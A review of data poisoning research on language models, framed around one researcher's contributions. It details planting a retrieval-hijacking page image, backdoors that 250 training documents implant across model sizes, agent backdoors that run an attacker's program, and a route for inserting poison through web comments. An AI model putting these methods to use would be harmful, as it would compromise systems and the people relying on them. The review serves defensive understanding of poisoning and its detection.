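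On CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, voting over the air scored 81 out of 100, compared with 90 without privacy. When each device used a separate channel, every vote needed enough noise to protect it on its own, and the score was only 23. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, even voting over the air dropped from 63 to 24. In a longer version of the paper, which Yilmaz and colleagues wrote with Li Qiao, the method lost only about one point on CIFAR-100 at the looser setting of ε = 5. The guarantee covers a single query, so a server that keeps sending queries gradually learns more. The devices must also be closely synchronized when they transmit, which is difficult in large networks.

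## Data poisoning research at the Alan Turing Institute

In his federated learning papers, Hasircioglu tried to keep sensitive data from leaking out of a model. His two experimental studies at the Turing are about data poisoning, in which harmful data gets into a model's training set.

Attackers can plant such data in a model's training set or in a document store, a collection of manuals, reports or other files that a system searches before it answers. Once a model has trained on poisoned data, deleting the documents doesn't undo the effect. Ordinary tests easily miss a backdoor planted this way because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. Poisoning a document store doesn't change the model. The attack works only when the system finds the planted document, and it ends when the operator removes that document.

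### One planted page image

Systems that search a document store usually work with extracted text, which loses charts and tables. A newer design stores a picture of every page. A retriever picks the pictures that best match the question, and a model that can read images uses them to answer. Shereen and colleagues posted their study of these systems in April 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

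In the main tests, the store held 1,000 pages and the attacker added one image. An attacker who knew exactly which models the system used could aim the image at a single question and supply a false answer. CLIP-L, an older retriever, always ranked the image first. Two newer retrievers, ColPali and GME, did so 40% to 80% of the time. Each figure comes from five attempts, so the differences between them are unreliable. The image never came up for unrelated questions, which would make it hard to notice.

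An image meant to spoil the answer to every question worked on CLIP-L, which ranked it first for at least 90% of the test questions, but ColPali and GME never ranked it first.

Attackers who didn't know the system did much worse, and the retrievers never picked images tuned on entirely different models. The exception was images that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced on request, which often ranked first when aimed at one question but steered the answers less well.

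Shereen and colleagues tested three defences against the fully informed attacker. Retrieving five pages instead of one weakened the planted image's effect, but an attacker who prepared for this could still influence systems that used CLIP-L. Rewording the questions made little difference, except that ColPali ranked the targeted image first in 20% of cases instead of 60%. The third defence was a model that judged whether the page and the answer fitted the question. Two of the three judges caught nearly every attack until the attacker tuned the image to fool the judge being used.

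They concluded that a judge does not make the system more robust. This seems too harsh, because images tuned against one judge did not fool the two stronger ones, so an operator who kept their choice of judge secret would still gain some protection. They also acknowledged that a system could easily detect a single planted image by answering from each page separately and comparing the results, though this is slower and can make ordinary answers worse.

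### The same 250 documents at every size

Earlier research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers generally train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to plant more documents to poison a larger model. The largest models would then be the hardest to poison.

The poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them contain about 420,000. For their main comparison, the researchers gave each model about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had estimated to be optimal. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of that data would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents. The same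 calculation for all four model sizes gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

To find out whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters, they trained models of these four sizes from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the amount of text shown in the table. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

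The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity (how unpredictable a text is) of the models' output on 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

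The four model sizes behaved most alike with 500 documents, when they all developed the backdoor at about the same stage of training. With 250, they varied more. In Anthropic's published results, the smallest model developed the backdoor last and ended with a rise of about 240, while the larger ones reached 400 or more. Since 100 documents were not enough, 250 is probably not far above the minimum for this attack.

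It is less clear why more clean text doesn't weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues pointed out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. The backdoor's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

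The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. According to a formula the researchers fitted to the results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They cautioned that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

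The number of examples needed can vary with the learning rate, which sets how strongly a model adjusts to each example. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, an 80% success rate required between 20 and 90 examples, depending on the learning rate.

### Harmful actions and safety training

Most attackers would want something more useful than gibberish or unexpected German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could make a model leak data or write insecure code, and Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found complex behaviours harder to plant. Leading models are also far larger than the largest in the study, which had 13 billion parameters.

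The German backdoor in Pythia slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning on clean data afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

A small test in an appendix imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and in Pythia it fell almost to zero. The test favoured the defender because the extra training corrected exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, whereas real developers would not know what to correct. Souly and colleagues did not put any of the 72 models through realistic safety training.

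A team that included two of their co-authors, Rando and Nicholas Carlini, studied both questions a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026). The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. It survived three stages of clean training after the poisoning, including reinforcement learning.

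They poisoned 0.1% of the data and counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was ordinary text that might appear in a user's request, the success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string planted in material the agent reads, the success rate was only about 10% even for the largest model.

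Clean training therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. But 0.1% of their data was about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate for producing a harmful action was 1.4%, in a single run. Those 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study.

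The experiment also doesn't show whether the number or the percentage matters for such behaviour, because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues say the 250-document study showed that its backdoors survive later training, but the study's own text contradicts this.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training in a later stage nearly eliminated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But in one setup, poisoning either of two stages alone had little effect, while poisoning both made the backdoor appear. A model that looks clean may therefore still be easier to poison again.

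Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in one with 709 million. Their poison, however, had no trigger and taught a general preference for one company over another. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may weaken a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in those conversations.

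### Getting poison in and finding it

Writing 250 documents is easy, but an attacker also has to get them into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing this by posting comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed developers' quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13% chance per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data.

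They considered this feasible with automated commenting. But they simulated the attack on saved copies of pages, and moderators and spam filters could make it less likely to succeed on live sites. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

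If poisoned data gets through, the usual tests of a model's abilities are unlikely to reveal it. In *PoisonForge (2026)*, ten poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 were enough to steer most of the 12 models tested under at least one configuration. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed within a point of the originals.

Looking for the trigger directly works better, but only in favourable conditions. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tried about 24,000 candidate triggers on the models and ranked them by how often each set off the unwanted behaviour. This identified the real trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but they had included that trigger among the candidates. A defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary but not every possible phrase, and some backdoors respond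 to a topic instead of particular words. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, never found the real one.

Another approach is to have a suspect model generate text freely and check whether it reproduces memorized poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning (2026)* tested this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to it.

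Researchers can also examine a model's internal signals. In *LLM Forensics (2026)*, these signals separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the model's behaviour. The researchers already knew the triggers, which a defender normally would not.

Developers may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in each of six models and trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed the one that made it switch to French. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no such effect.

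They suggested that developers could plant their own backdoors and later remove them, in the hope that this would also remove an attacker's. However, backdoors that produced one fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The team also planted most of the backdoors in the same way, so the method may work less well against an attacker who plants them differently.

### Hasircioglu's part and the case for publishing

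The contribution note in the 250-document paper lists Alexandra Souly, Rando, Ed Chapman and Xander Davies as core contributors. Rando designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from Carlini and Erik Jones, and Souly did most of the work on Pythia and fine-tuning. Chapman and Davies ran the earlier experiments that led to the main hypothesis.

Hasircioglu, Shereen, Mougan and Mavroudis contributed to the experimental design, the analysis of results and the discussion, and ran various experiments in the appendices. The note doesn't specify which of those experiments were his, so he can't be credited with the fitted formula or the imitation of safety training, although both come from appendices. The central experiment was other people's work. He is fourth of six authors on the visual document paper.

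Hicks and Mavroudis wrote the Turing's public account, *LLMs may be more vulnerable to data poisoning than we thought*. In comments quoted in The Independent's *ChatGPT and other AI models can be ‘poisoned’ to spew gibberish*, they called the results "surprising and concerning" and thought an attacker could create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles relatively easily. Anthropic was more reserved, arguing that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The estimate by Graf and colleagues supports Anthropic's point about this difficulty, but also suggests that a determined attacker could get material in.

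The closest Hasircioglu has come to a public position is the ethics statement he shares with his twelve co-authors on the 250-document paper. They accepted that publication might encourage attackers, but argued that the attacks were already known, that they had not shown one surviving realistic safety training, and that they were not releasing code or data. They also thought publicity would help defenders more, because an attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

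This last argument assumes that defenders can recognise poison. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method they tested reliably reveals every backdoor, so defenders benefit less in practice from moving second. The case for warning developers is stronger, because those who assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data would have underestimated the risk to their largest models.
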